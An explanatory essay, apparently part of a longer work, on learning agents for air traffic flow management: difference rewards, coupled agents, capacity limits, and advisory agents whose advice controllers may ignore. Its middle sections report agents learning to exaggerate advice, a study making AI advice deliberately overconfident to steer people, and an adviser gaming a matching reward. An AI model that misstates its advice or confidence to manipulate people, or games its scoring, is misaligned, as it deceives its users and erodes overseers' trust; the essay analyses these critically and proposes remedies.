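When the agents' contributions do add up, a designer can skip the averages. Agogino and Tumer (2008), in *Regulating Air Traffic Flow with Coupled Agents*, held the other agents' orders constant and ran FACET once for each possible order of each agent. The others' contributions are the same in every run, so they cancel. With n agents and m possible orders, this takes 1 + m × n simulations before learning starts. For 40 agents with three orders each, that is 121 simulations, whereas computing D exactly would take 41 per round, or 20,500 over 500 rounds.

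### Results for the same amount of computation

Tumer and Agogino compared the methods after the same number of simulations. The simplest competing method was random search, which tries random sets of orders and keeps the best. Agogino and Tumer repeated the comparison in a 2012 paper with 20 agents, 1,000 aircraft and α = 5 in that paper's formula. Because G differs between the two columns, only the percentages can be compared across them.

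| Method | G, 2007 | Cost compared with team reward | G, 2012 | Cost compared with team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated D | −233 | 44% lower | −4,282 | 16% lower |
| Exact D | −277 | 33% lower | −4,716 | 8% lower |
| Team reward | −413 | | −5,109 | |
| Random search | −639 | 55% higher | −6,492 | 27% higher |
| Exact D, 21 times the computation | −220 | 47% lower | −3,757 | 26% lower |

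In 2007, exact D beat the team reward with only 100 rounds of learning to the team reward's 2,100. The estimate did better still because it could use all 2,100 rounds. Its gap to exact D given 21 times the computation was small enough to be chance. In 2012, the estimate did 14% worse than that benchmark, so its errors mattered more with 1,000 aircraft.

The ranking stayed much the same when Tumer and Agogino raised the number of agents from 20 to 50, and when they raised α from 0.5 to 0.75. The team reward and random search fell furthest behind at middle values of α, where the agents had to trade delay against congestion. When congestion was the only goal, every method found a perfect solution, which was to order spacing so wide that no traffic got through. Tumer and Agogino say this is of little practical interest, but it shows what a good optimiser does with an incomplete G.

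The benefit does not seem to depend on one learning algorithm. In *Evolving Distributed Agents for Managing Air Traffic*, Agogino and Tumer (2007) used an evolutionary method, and agents using difference evaluations performed 30% better than agents using the system evaluation directly. This supports Tumer's advice to think about what agents learn before how they learn it.

### When several agents control the same flight

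The estimate is wrong when the agents' effects are not additive. Agogino and Tumer describe four agents along one route, each of which diverts half of the aircraft scheduled to pass its fix. After three such orders, only an eighth of the aircraft remain on the route, so the fourth order diverts about 6% of the original traffic (they give 7%). A fourth agent that assumes independence would calculate that its order diverts 50%.

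Ground delays overlap too. If two agents order different delays for one flight, the simulation applies the shorter one. This rule is simple, but an agent that ordered a four-hour delay may receive the reward for a two-hour delay and mistakenly use it to update its estimate for four hours.

Agogino and Tumer addressed this by grouping the agents along the same jet route. The table of averages then has an entry for every combination of orders within the group, and D compares the combination that occurred with the same combination after one agent's order is replaced with the default. Only the groups have to be independent of one another. With three orders per agent, the number of combinations grows from nine for two agents to 243 for five. Agogino and Tumer expected small groups to be enough in most cases, since an aircraft typically passes through only a few fixes.

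The simulation had 40 agents and 300 aircraft, of which 75 headed into light congestion and 225 into heavy congestion. Most aircraft passed two fixes, so the agents were mostly coupled in pairs. In separate experiments, the agents controlled spacing, ground delays or reroutes. The group reward improved performance by up to 20% over difference rewards that ignored the coupling. Agents using an estimated version of the group reward learned more slowly, because it had more averages to fill in, but they did well in the end.

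A harder rerouting test most resembles the earlier example of agents A and B, which kept sending flights into each other's sectors. Every aircraft had two congested sectors ahead of it, and an agent at each could divert it, but too many diversions created a third area of congestion. To increase the pressure, Agogino and Tumer set the capacity of a congested sector to zero, as if other traffic had already filled it. The group reward with precomputed counterfactuals did much better than the rewards that ignored coupling, but the estimated group reward did not. Agogino and Tumer conclude that agents using the estimated reward no longer ignored their coupling but were hampered by poor estimates instead.

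A difference reward stops agents from hindering each other only if the designer can measure what each agent did. Agents on the same route can each have a correctly defined reward and still learn from incorrect reward values. In a further test with 100 aircraft and groups of one to five agents, all the difference rewards did equally well when no agents were coupled, and accounting for the coupling helped more as group size increased.

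Real traffic may cause similar trouble. The 2012 paper also used historical data from the Chicago and New York airspaces, and on the Chicago data the agents with estimated D did no better than those with the team reward. Poor estimates are one plausible reason. Whatever the cause, the result is a reason not to rely on the artificial scenarios, in which the experimenters chose the flight plans and where congestion would occur.

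### Hard limits on capacity

In the experiments so far, agents could overload a sector if that saved enough delay. Curran, Agogino and Tumer removed that option in *Addressing Hard Constraints in the Air Traffic Problem* (2013). Each of the 35,844 aircraft in a 14-hour window was an agent that chose a ground delay of 0 to 10 minutes. A *greedy scheduler*, a program that fixes each problem without planning ahead, then checked the flight plans. If a flight would take any sector over capacity, the scheduler held it on the ground for another minute, and repeated this until no sector was over capacity. G was then the negative of the total delay.

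Curran and colleagues valued aircraft as agents because each aircraft has its own policy and because aircraft are easy to divide into groups. This reverses the 2007 argument that aircraft are too numerous to make good agents.

Computing D exactly was far too slow with the scheduler, because removing one aircraft meant rescheduling all the others. Curran and colleagues therefore grouped the aircraft by the sectors they use, and each agent's reward counted only the delay in its own group. This made the computation up to 1,000 times faster, and the agents performed up to 30% better than the scheduler alone.

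Partitioning brings back a milder form of the local reward. The partitions overlapped somewhat, so an aircraft could delay flights in another partition without losing any reward. A few large partitions gave better results than many small ones but took longer to compute. The project summary, *Distributed Coordination of Agents For Air Traffic Flow Management*, recommends many partitions for speed and few for accuracy.

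A hard limit also settles the argument over α, by giving congestion an infinite weight. That suits a limit that nobody may exceed, but the FAA's sector figure is a trigger for closer attention. Unlike the scheduler, a human manager can decide that one aircraft too many for five minutes is better than a string of delays.

Curran, Agogino and Tumer (2014), in *Using Reward/Utility Based Impact Scores in Partitioning*, later partitioned the agents without using any knowledge of the airspace. Their program, RUBI, removes one agent from the simulation, records how much every other agent's local reward changes, and groups the agents that affect each other most. They report a 37% improvement in performance and a 510-fold speed-up per simulation step over approaches without partitions. RUBI could split the traffic into 61 independent groups, compared with only 3 when partitioning by sectors.

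RUBI's scores come close to directly measuring which agents hinder which others, but the program adds up the absolute size of each change, so the scores don't distinguish hindering from helping. A designer who kept the plus and minus signs could use the same procedure to look for conflicting objectives before deployment.

### Where the gains of 80 and 90% come from

The abstract of the 2007 paper reports that difference rewards reduce congestion by up to 45% compared with a team reward and up to 67% compared with random search. These figures roughly match the 2007 results in the table, although the table measures delay and congestion together. In 2008, Tumer and Agogino raised the figures to 80% and 85%, and the 2012 abstract gives 80% and 90%. No result in either half of the table comes near an 80% improvement over the team reward. Even exact D, with 21 times the computation, reached only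 47% and 26%.

The 2008 graphs suggest an explanation. If the headline figure refers to G, it must come from the ground-delay experiment, where the scores range from −3,500 to −500 and so allow an improvement of 80 or 85%. The miles-in-trail scores all lie between −1,700 and −900, which allows at most 47%, and the reroute scores lie between −1,100 and −500, which allows at most 55%.

Ground delays are hard to coordinate because how the delay is spread across flights matters more than its total. For example, 60 flights might be due in the same hour at a sector that can take 20 an hour, with agents that can order no delay, two hours or four. If every flight waits two hours, the delays total 120 hours and the overload happens two hours later. If 20 leave on time, 20 wait two hours and 20 wait four, the total is the same, but only 20 flights reach the sector in any hour. The effect of each order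 therefore depends heavily on all the others. Tumer and Agogino say that the team reward and random search did particularly poorly in this experiment.

A gain of 80% is therefore credible for a difficult coordination problem with coarse options, but it is a poor guide to what the agents would add to ordinary traffic management, where the choice is typically between smaller delays. For spacing, the most developed of the three cases, the 16% gain in the 2012 table seems a more sensible expectation, though the gain can be zero, as it was in Chicago.

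Random search is also a weak competitor. Forty agents with three orders each have about 12 billion billion possible combinations, but the 2008 graphs stop after 500 steps. The papers call random search a current industry approach, but experienced traffic managers do not choose spacing orders at random. Neither the 2007 nor the 2008 papers compare the agents with an experienced person's plan, or with a conventional optimiser that has the same forecast. The greedy scheduler in the 2013 study is a stronger baseline because it already removes all congestion. The agents' improvement of up to 30% over it is arguably the most impressive result in the series.

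### Was it agreement with G that helped?

A team reward and exact D both agree perfectly with G, so an advantage over the team reward in these comparisons shows the value of a clearer learning signal. It does not show what happens when agents' objectives conflict. Testing that requires a comparison with a local reward, which the FACET papers from 2007 and 2008 do not include.

In Proper and Tumer's simulation of American airspace, agents with difference rewards did better than agents with local or team rewards. Proper and Tumer built a faster simulator, FEATS, which processes 26,000 flights a second, and put agents at fixes around busy airports. The local reward used only information available to the individual agent. The difference reward came from a neural network trained on 10,000 random examples to predict G. In a larger, invented airspace with 400 airports, 395 agents and 14,295 flights,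 the difference reward's lead grew. The local reward did very poorly there, which Proper and Tumer attribute to the lack of coordination between agents.

This is the best evidence in the series that badly chosen rewards make air traffic agents hinder one another and that better rewards largely stop it. The later paper *Multiagent Learning with a Noisy Global Reward Signal* (Proper and Tumer, 2013) reports a 25% saving over the team reward for air traffic, again well below 80%.

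No controllers, pilots or traffic managers took part in any of these experiments. When an agent in FACET ordered aircraft to fly 25 miles apart, they flew exactly 25 miles apart. The simulation left out merging streams by hand, missed calls and controllers who might settle for 18 miles. (A 2009 study by Agogino and Tumer added simulated controllers who could ignore the agents.) The score also left out the work of carrying out the orders, so the agents might have stopped hindering one another while making that work harder. Agogino and Tumer write that the FAA will not accept black-box solutions and needs an explanation for each new decision, but they did not test whether anyone could explain the agents' orders.

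The claim that the method is "readily deployable" therefore goes too far. A plan that works when everyone follows it exactly must also work when some people don't. FACET was still a respectable choice of simulator, and its wide use made the results easier for aviation experts to judge.

### What later studies have added

Singh, Kumar and Lau independently tested difference rewards in *Learning and Exploiting Shaped Reward Models for Large Scale Multiagent RL* (2021). Their agents were aircraft that controlled their own speed, so the task was closer to keeping aircraft separated than to managing traffic flow. A neural network learned to predict the reward from how many aircraft in each situation took each action, regardless of which aircraft they were. The program then calculated each agent's difference reward from how the prediction changed when one more or one fewer aircraft took an action.

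Singh and colleagues trained agents on 20 days of traffic around Heathrow and tested them on 10 other days. This was a harder test than the FACET agents faced, because those agents were scored on the same flights they had trained on. The learned difference reward did much better than rival methods on the new days. Learning with the team reward made no visible progress, and Singh and colleagues left it out of their graphs.

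Singh and colleagues compared the difference reward with, among others, a separation method that Brittain and Wei published in 2019, which penalises both aircraft when they come closer than a threshold distance. *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller* (2019), a related paper by the same researchers, sets that distance at 3 nautical miles, with a smaller penalty for aircraft within 10 nautical miles of each other and none for the rest. Because it penalises both aircraft, this reward is less selfish than one that counts only an aircraft's own delay. In light traffic the method did about as well as the difference reward, so a simple local penalty may be good enough where few aircraft interact. The method fell behind as traffic became denser, and did worst of all the methods when Singh and colleagues increased the number of sectors.

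Singh and colleagues also replayed the recorded Heathrow traffic, and on most days all the learning methods matched or beat the replay. This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing agents with human controllers, but the comparison is unfair because only the agents had trained to improve the score it used. The controllers were also dealing with real pilots and real weather, and they had goals that the score did not include.

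Methods for estimating D have also improved. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) applies the subtraction to the reward itself, which avoids the difficulty of training a critic to predict all future rewards. Where the reward function is unknown, a network learns it first. This is Proper and Tumer's basic approach in a form that suits other problems. Singh and colleagues' version assumes a large number of agents, and in a navigation task with only three it did worse than two of its rivals.

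Other work has developed learning agents further without settling which reward is best. In *A Deep Ensemble Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach for Air Traffic Control* (2020), Ghosh, Laguna and colleagues trained a system to suggest speed changes to controllers. The system learns when to rely on a local model and when to rely on one with a wider view, and it beat three other methods on a real dataset with thousands of aircraft. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (2022) describes several flow studies in which multiple agents cleared hot spots and reduced overall delay by holding aircraft, changing departures or cooperating. *A Bibliometric Analysis and Review on Reinforcement Learning for Transportation Applications* (2022) covers the 2007 fix agents and still calls for tests of such methods in more complicated and practical scenarios.

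The most recent result complicates the case against local decisions. *Decentralized Autonomous Traffic Management through Corridor Networks* (2026) studies agents in air corridors, which are lanes reserved for drones, air taxis and other autonomous aircraft. The agents trained in a single corridor. Without retraining, they then kept traffic flowing well through whole networks of corridors that merged and split, with different traffic densities and aircraft of different performance. No central program directed the agents, and they coordinated only locally, when entering, crossing and leaving a corridor.

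This is consistent with the poor results for local rewards, because an agent can be trained on a score that covers everyone and still act on what is nearby. The corridors also remove some of the need for coordination by fixing where streams of traffic may meet. In ordinary airspace, where a reroute can send an aircraft into almost any neighbouring sector, the agents would have to do more of the coordination themselves.

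## What should an agent aim at when a human may ignore its advice?

In the FACET experiments, aircraft carried out every order exactly. In a real control room, the agent would more likely give advice, and Tumer says agents are added "to help humans make better decisions". A *suggestion agent* advises a human, who decides whether to act on the advice. Its *compliance rate* is the share of its suggestions that humans follow.

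Designers can reward an advisory agent for giving good advice or for the traffic that results. When controllers follow only some of the advice, these two rewards can teach the agent to recommend different actions.

### The 2009 study of suggestion agents

In *Learning Indirect Actions in Complex Domains*, Agogino and Tumer (2009) objected to automated systems that leave controllers "out of the loop". They considered such systems technically dangerous, because they may not cope with a sudden development, and politically charged, because of what they imply about the controllers' role. They instead proposed agents that make suggestions to controllers, and described two problems with this approach.

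An advisory agent's suggestions have to pass through other agents, the controllers and the environment before they change the traffic, so the agent has trouble learning which suggestions work. Some controllers will also be unwilling to follow the suggestions, and others will be unable to, for instance because they have no room to slow a stream of aircraft down.

*NASA proposes new air traffic control system* (Johnson, 2010) describes agents that could, for example, suggest that an aircraft wait a few minutes before taking off if delays at its destination would otherwise force it to circle on arrival. The controller would decide, since the controller may be the only one who knows the whole situation at the airport. The agents would not advise on guiding aircraft through takeoff and landing.

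Agogino and Tumer designed a reward structure for agents whose suggestions controllers may ignore, and tested it on historical traffic data combined with a simulation of traffic flow around New York City. The agents improved system performance by up to 20% over controllers alone, and the gain shrank gradually as fewer controllers followed the suggestions. Because the controllers were simulated, the result is evidence that agents can learn even when controllers sometimes ignore their advice, but it does not show how often real controllers would comply.

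### Writing the human into the objective

The system objective G depends on what the humans do, not on what the agents suggest. If s stands for all the suggestions and a for the actions that the humans then take, the best an agent can do is to maximise the average of G over the likely responses:

J(s) = Σₐ P(a | s) G(a)

Here P(a | s) is the probability that the humans take the actions a after receiving the suggestions s. In *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*, Ma, Bastianello and colleagues (2026) define the cost of a recommendation this way. They point out that the compliance rate alone is not enough if the alternatives have different costs. A controller who rejects a spacing of 20 miles might order 15 miles or none at all, so the agent needs the probability of each.

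Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, use a simpler model, in which people either follow the advice or do what they usually do:

what people do = θ × the advice + (1 − θ) × their usual practice

The compliance rate, θ, can be low. In one field experiment, merchants overrode a decision tool's recommendations 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by nearly 6%.

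The difference reward also carries over. For a suggestion agent, the natural default is to make no suggestion:

Dᵢ = G(what the humans did) − G(what they would have done without suggestion i)

The agent is scored on the difference its suggestion made, so it earns nothing for a refused suggestion or for advice to do what the controller would have done anyway. If it were scored on how many of its suggestions people accept, it could do very well by recommending what controllers were already going to do. The earlier proof that D agrees with G still holds, as long as suggestion i does not change how the other controllers respond to their own suggestions.

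In the three-fix example, suppose the controllers send all their aircraft unless an agent persuades them to hold two. One fix is already holding and another is sending. If the agent at the remaining fix suggests a hold and the controller agrees, the cost falls from 65 to 45 and the agent's reward is 20. If the controller refuses, the reward is 0. With 70% compliance the average reward is 14, and the agent needs about 2 attempts before that average is likely to be twice its standard error. With 10% compliance the average is 2, and the agent needs about 36 attempts.

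Here, unlike in FACET, estimating the counterfactual requires predicting what a person would have done as well as where aircraft would have flown. No traffic simulator can predict the person's actions without a model of that person.

The agent's estimate for 20 miles in trail reflects how controllers currently respond to that suggestion, not the effect of aircraft actually flying 20 miles apart. The same problem arose in the earlier case of the controller who delivered less spacing than the agent ordered.

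### Partial compliance changes the best advice

If every controller complies, the agents should advise holding at two of the three fixes. This gives a penalty of 45, compared with 60 for advising holding at all three. Suppose instead that each controller complies with probability 0.7, independently of the others.

If the agents advise two fixes, both controllers comply with probability 0.49, one does with probability 0.42 and neither does with probability 0.09. The expected cost is

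0.49 × 45 + 0.42 × 65 + 0.09 × 125 = 60.6

If they advise all three, the probabilities of three, two, one and no holds are 0.343, 0.441, 0.189 and 0.027, and the expected cost is

0.343 × 60 + 0.441 × 45 + 0.189 × 65 + 0.027 × 125 = 56.1

So advising three fixes to hold is now better, although nobody would choose to have all three hold. The third suggestion is a backup in case a human ignores one of the others.

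| Compliance rate | Expected cost, two advised to hold | Expected cost, three advised to hold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.0 | **64.4** |
| 70% | 60.6 | **56.1** |
| 80% | **54.6** | 55.2 |
| 90% | **49.4** | 56.6 |
| 100% | **45.0** | 60.0 |

The best advice switches from three to two at a compliance rate of about 79%.

This depends on the controllers deciding independently. Suppose instead they either all comply or all refuse, perhaps because they share a supervisor who sometimes tells the whole shift to ignore the tool. If they comply 70% of the time, the average cost is 69 for advising two and 79.5 for advising three, because a spare is useless when all the suggestions fail together. The average compliance rate is therefore not enough to determine which advice is better.

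Controllers may also follow a suggestion in part. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI, lists three options for a controller: accept the recommendation, override it or modify it. If every controller modified the advice by holding one aircraft instead of two, advising two fixes would cost 65 and advising all three would cost 50, so the agents would again do better by recommending more holding than should take place.

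*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found that people often followed AI advice only in part in an experiment on pension investments. When the AI's recommendations differed, the portfolios people finally chose differed by about 28 to 40% as much. This is a reason not to model every controller's response as a yes or a no, although the evidence comes from investors.

### Why agents learn to exaggerate

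An agent rewarded only for results will discover this by trial and error. At 70% compliance, the third suggestion lowers the expected cost by 4.5, so it earns a positive difference reward on average, and the agent learns to make it. The reward agrees perfectly with G, and it teaches the agent to ask for more than would be good if everyone complied.

If compliance rises from 70% to 100% while the agents still advise three holds, the cost rises from 56.1 to 60, when it could have fallen to 45. The cost of advising three holds is lowest at about 79% compliance, and beyond that point higher compliance makes the traffic worse. Compliance could rise for ordinary reasons, such as a training course or a manager's instruction. It could also rise for a few hours because the controllers are too busy to question the advice, which is probably when an unnecessary hold does the most harm.

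Overestimating compliance does less harm here than underestimating it. Agents that assume full compliance and get 70% do 4.5 worse than they need to, compared with 15 worse for agents that assume 70% and get full compliance. A designer who thinks the two rates are equally likely should have the agents advise two holds.

In a test like Agogino and Tumer's, an agent that advises three holds looks very robust because its results hardly change, and even improve slightly, when compliance drops from 100% to 70%. The gradual decline in the 2009 study is reassuring about refusals, but a test should also raise compliance above the level at which the agents learned.

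#### Exaggerating a single number

The same thing can happen with one agent and one controller. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model a person who takes a weighted average of their own judgement and the advice they receive. Their main subject is an adviser whose client may also consult an AI assistant, but if nobody consults the assistant, their formula for the best advice reduces to

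advice = r + (r − μ₀) / w

Here r is the decision the adviser aims for, μ₀ is what the person would choose unaided, and w is the weight the person gives the advice relative to their own judgement.

Suppose a controller would space aircraft 10 miles apart and the agent is aiming for 20. If the controller gives the agent's suggestion the same weight as their own judgement (w = 1), the agent should suggest 30, and the controller settles on 20. If the controller gives the suggestion a third as much weight as their own judgement, the agent should suggest 50. A new controller who does exactly what the agent suggests would then space the aircraft 50 miles apart, two and a half times the intended distance.

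Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting experiment with 69 participants. Participants who received recommendations from both a company's AI and a personal AI gave roughly a third of the weight to their own first guess. The researchers tried shifting one recommendation to offset a predictable error in the other, which reduced but did not eliminate the average error of the final forecasts. Their rule for choosing the shift assumed that people gave no weight to their first guess, so an adviser that distorts its advice needs a good model of the person receiving it.

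#### Evidence from people

The clearest evidence that this kind of tuning produces exaggeration is in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022). Participants answered questions with two possible answers, such as which city a photograph showed, by marking their answer and their confidence on a sliding scale. They then saw advice on the same scale and could change their response. The advice was presented as coming from an AI, but it was really the average answer of earlier participants, which was right about 80% of the time. People changed their response only about half the time.

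Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a program to predict how people would respond to advice, then used it to adjust the confidence shown with the advice so that people's final answers would be as good as possible. The adjustment never changed which answer the advice favoured, but it made the advice overconfident, greatly raising the confidence shown even where it had originally been low.

New participants then received either the original or the overconfident advice. The overconfident version improved accuracy on nearly all of the four tasks. In a repeat of two of the tasks with British participants, it raised final accuracy by 5.2 percentage points. So an adviser can get better results from people by misstating how sure it is, at least for a while.

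There are good reasons not to copy this in a control room. In the study, the advice was generally more accurate than the people receiving it, who were not experts. An experienced controller often knows something the agent doesn't, and exaggerated confidence makes the controller less likely to use that knowledge. The study also did not follow people over time, so they had little chance to notice that the advice was overconfident. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that "in our experiments, the AI can mislead the user", and do not consider the method suitable for practical use.

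#### When people adjust to the exaggeration

Over months, people would change how they respond to an agent's advice. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) models patients who receive a daily treatment recommendation from an app. Each recommendation can affect how likely the patient is to follow later ones. Recommendations are a burden and following them is tiring, but following them can also build confidence, which makes patients more likely to continue. An agent that optimizes only for today's result will ignore these effects.

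An agent that exaggerates could lead the controller to discount its advice, which would then reward it for exaggerating more. In the spacing example, the controller who gives the advice equal weight hears 30 miles when 20 would do. After a few weeks, the controller notices that 30 is too much and gives the advice less weight. The agent's reward then favours suggesting 50, which gives the controller even more reason to discount it. The average spacing might stay close to 20 throughout, with no sign of a problem in G, but the controller could no longer take the advice at face value.

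*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a related process in theory. An adviser learns which messages to send from the payoffs they bring, while the person receiving them always makes the best possible response. If the two have the same preferences, the adviser learns to send informative messages, even if its messages carry no information at first. If their preferences differ, no stable outcome exists and the learning cycles, although the messages stay highly informative.

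This is more encouraging than the spiral, because a message can be useful without being literally true. If every controller knew that "30 miles" meant 20, nothing would go wrong. But a controller is not a perfect responder, and new staff would have to learn the code. During a cycle, even experienced controllers would have to keep relearning it.

### Rewarding the advice as if people had followed it

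A designer can remove the incentive to exaggerate by scoring advice on what would have happened if the controllers had followed it. In the three-fix example, this score is −45 for advising two holds and −60 for advising three, whatever the compliance rate, so the agents learn to advise two. At 70% compliance, the actual results of advising two are on average 4.5 points worse than those of advising three.

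The designer has to calculate each agent's reward as if controllers followed all the suggestions, not just that agent's own. Suppose the designer assumes only that the agent's own controller complies, and uses the other controllers' real decisions. If the agents at the other two fixes suggest holds and each controller complies 70% of the time, a hold at the third fix lowers the cost by 6.45 on average, so the agent there still learns to suggest the spare hold.

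Ignoring people's responses altogether is also risky. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give an example in which the advice leads people into an unfamiliar situation where their usual next step is wrong. If people always followed the advice, it would raise their return from 0.50 to 0.55. If they follow it slightly less than half the time, the return drops to about 0.27. The advice is better than no advice only if people follow it more than 95% of the time. They also prove that, for any level of partial compliance, there are problems with arbitrarily large losses.

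In air traffic control, for example, an agent might suggest rerouting flights through a sector that can take them only if its controller also spaces them out. If the controller accepts the flights but doesn't space them out, the sector is worse off than it was before the advice. Here, an agent that allowed for partial compliance would suggest less, and might recommend leaving the traffic alone. So it makes sense to choose the advice as if people will follow it, then check how it performs if they follow only part of it.

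Designers also need a trustworthy way to score advice that nobody followed. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) shows that scoring advice by how well it matches an expert's can fail. The paper describes an adviser that helps another AI agent answer questions. Each run of that agent took about four minutes and cost about a dollar, so the researchers instead rewarded the adviser for matching a teacher's recommendations. The reward rose from 0.57 to 0.74 during training, but the adviser had learned to recommend the same option for almost every question, because that option alone earned 0.67 of the credit available for the choice. A traffic agent scored on how closely it matches expert advice could similarly learn to suggest 20 miles in trail every day.

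### Limiting what an agent may suggest

Another remedy is to restrict the suggestions themselves. The simplest restriction is a cap, such as no more than two holds for this sector or no spacing above 25 miles. A cap is easy to explain to controllers, and it limits the damage if everyone suddenly complies. It is also crude, because three holds would be right on a day when 18 aircraft are heading for the sector instead of 15.

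A more flexible limit is to simulate each set of suggestions as if all of them were followed, and withdraw any suggestion that makes the result worse. In the three-fix example, this would remove the third hold on an ordinary day but allow it on the busier one.

Designers can also penalize the agent for each suggestion. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) proposes an adviser that estimates how likely a person is to accept its advice and stays silent unless the expected benefit outweighs the penalty for advising. A penalty of 5 points per suggestion would remove the spare hold at 70% compliance, where the hold is worth 4.5 points, but not at 50%, where it is worth 10.6. The penalty reduces interruptions, which controllers may appreciate for its own sake, but it doesn't reliably stop exaggeration.

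### Learning compliance openly

The remaining option is to let the agent account for compliance but have it report its compliance estimate separately from its advice. An agent trained only on results combines the two, so when it suggests 30 miles, nobody can tell whether it is aiming for 30 or aiming for 20 and expecting controllers to apply less than it suggests.

Ma and colleagues' algorithm uses records of how people responded to past recommendations, with random noise added to protect individual records, to find the recommendation with the lowest expected cost. In simulations of a driver following another car, its recommendations did better than one chosen without considering whether the driver would comply. The drivers' responses were synthetic. The method also assumes that people's habits did not change while the records were being collected, so it would have to start again after a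 training course or a change of staff.

An agent can sometimes choose its advice without a precise estimate of how often people refuse it. Ma and colleagues found that an upper limit on the refusal rate lets the agent rule out some recommendations before it looks at any records. In the three-fix example, knowing that at least 80% of controllers comply is enough, because advising two holds is better at every rate above that.

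Most of the data for such estimates already exists. *Keeping an Eye on AI* notes that air traffic control systems log every action controllers take, including what they say to pilots. To support these estimates, the logs would also have to include the agent's suggestions and distinguish those that controllers modify from those they reject.

If there is time, the agents can ask the controllers in turn instead of guessing who will comply. They advise holding at two fixes, wait for the answers, and advise it at the third only if a controller refuses. At 70% compliance, the expected cost is 50.9, compared with 56.1 for asking all three at once. With full compliance, asking in turn has a cost of 45. It is better than either fixed plan at any level of partial compliance, and each suggestion is still a good one if the controller follows it. It suits flow decisions made an hour or two ahead much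 better than those made ten minutes ahead.

But openness can reduce compliance, because a controller who sees that a backup fix is available has a reason to refuse and let someone else do the work. The agents could spread the requests evenly and publish the totals, so that others would notice if someone always refused. Even so, asking in turn seems a much better use of information about compliance than teaching an agent to overstate its advice.

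### When the advice goes to other agents

Advice can also go the other way, from a human to learning agents. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Zerbel and Tumer describe *Counterfactual Agent Suggestions*, in which a supervisor outside the team guides agents while they learn. They write that the supervisor can be thought of as a human user.

The method is for tasks that need several agents to do the right thing at once. In the paper's example, agents have to watch every side of a building-like polygon, because a moving target can hide on any unwatched side. A hexagon needs six agents and a triangle three. An agent that arrives alone at either shape achieves nothing, so its difference reward is zero and it never learns that going there would be worthwhile with partners.

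An earlier reward called D++ deals with this by imagining that the agent had n copies of itself as partners:

D++ = [G(with n imaginary partners) − G(as it is)] / n

Suppose covering the hexagon is worth 60 points and covering the triangle is worth 30. A lone agent at the hexagon needs five more agents, so it receives 60 / 5 = 12. At the triangle it needs two more, so it receives 30 / 2 = 15. Both rewards encourage it to stay, although five more agents are much less likely to arrive than two.

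With Counterfactual Agent Suggestions, the supervisor can suggest imaginary partners of two kinds, *helpful partners*, which complete the task, and *null partners*, which do nothing. An agent at the triangle that gets helpful partners still receives 15, while an agent at the hexagon that gets null partners receives 0 and learns to go elsewhere. The reward formula stays the same, and the supervisor needs to know only which joint actions it prefers, not how each agent should behave or how it works internally. In simulations, teams that received suggestions settled on the desired behaviour more reliably than teams with the same formula and no suggestions, and the advantage extended to larger teams.

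The same idea might help in the earlier case where two agents are stuck spacing traffic by distance, although both would do better spacing it by time. An imaginary neighbour that already spaces by time would let each agent learn how much they would gain if both switched.

These agents cannot refuse a suggestion, because it enters the calculation of their reward. The supervisor therefore has no compliance rate to estimate and no reason to exaggerate to make up for refusals. But nobody filters out the supervisor's mistakes either. For example, a null partner makes the hexagon look worthless, although it is worth twice as much as the triangle to a team large enough to cover it. Once real partners have completed a task, the method returns to the ordinary difference reward, so six agents that covered the hexagon would each receive the full 60. But agents that have learned to avoid the hexagon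 may never cover it, and so may never learn its value.

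## Should an agent recommend the best solution or the one the controller would choose?

How often controllers follow advice depends partly on the solution recommended. Suppose two aircraft, A and B, are about to cross at right angles at the same height and speed. A controller can turn A behind B, turn B behind A, turn B in front of A, or turn both slightly. All four can be safe, and the best choice depends on the importance of added distance, fuel and the controller's attention. Westin (2017) notes in *Strategic Conformance* that controllers often prefer to turn one aircraft behind the other because the pair then needs less watching. Another common choice is to turn both so that they share the detour.

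An algorithm that minimises distance may recommend something that a particular controller would never do. Westin argues that controllers may reject such advice because its reasoning is hidden and different from their own, so an agent should solve conflicts the way the individual controller does. *Conformance* is how closely the advice matches that controller's method. A controller given familiar advice will probably assume that the reasoning behind it is familiar too, and spend less effort working it out.

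The opposing view is that an agent that copies the controller adds little, because accepting its advice changes nothing. The agent may also repeat mistakes it could have caught. Copying does help a controller who would otherwise have acted late or missed the conflict. Westin expects its direct benefits to be speed and a lighter workload, not better solutions. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) calls the trade-off between optimisation and acceptance a central challenge for decision aids.

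### Controllers who judged their own solutions

Earlier projects had tried to base advice on controllers' strategies, but could not guarantee that it matched any particular controller. Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst avoided this problem by replaying controllers' recorded solutions instead of building an adviser. In their study, which Westin's thesis describes in full, sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first resolved a series of conflicts by hand. Two to three weeks later, they received advice that they believed came from an automated system. Half of it replayed the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict, and half replayed a colleague's different but workable solution. The researchers had rotated the traffic scenarios and renamed the entry and exit points, and the controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised the replays.

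| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average time to respond | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

The controllers judged 512 pieces of advice, and the gap of 18 percentage points is too large to be explained by chance. They also agreed more strongly with their own solutions. This is good evidence that conformance affects acceptance, at least when a system is new to its users.

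The study is weaker evidence about whether an agent should recommend the best solution, because it compared controllers' own solutions with a colleague's, not with better ones. It therefore doesn't show how often controllers would reject advice that clearly improved on their own solutions. The simulation also ran at four times real speed, didn't allow altitude changes, and showed safe and unsafe headings on a display that differed from the controllers' normal equipment.

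The amount of traffic mattered about as much as conformance. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quieter ones. Westin suggests that time pressure led them to evaluate the advice less fully, which fits the earlier concern that controllers may accept more advice when they are too busy to question it.

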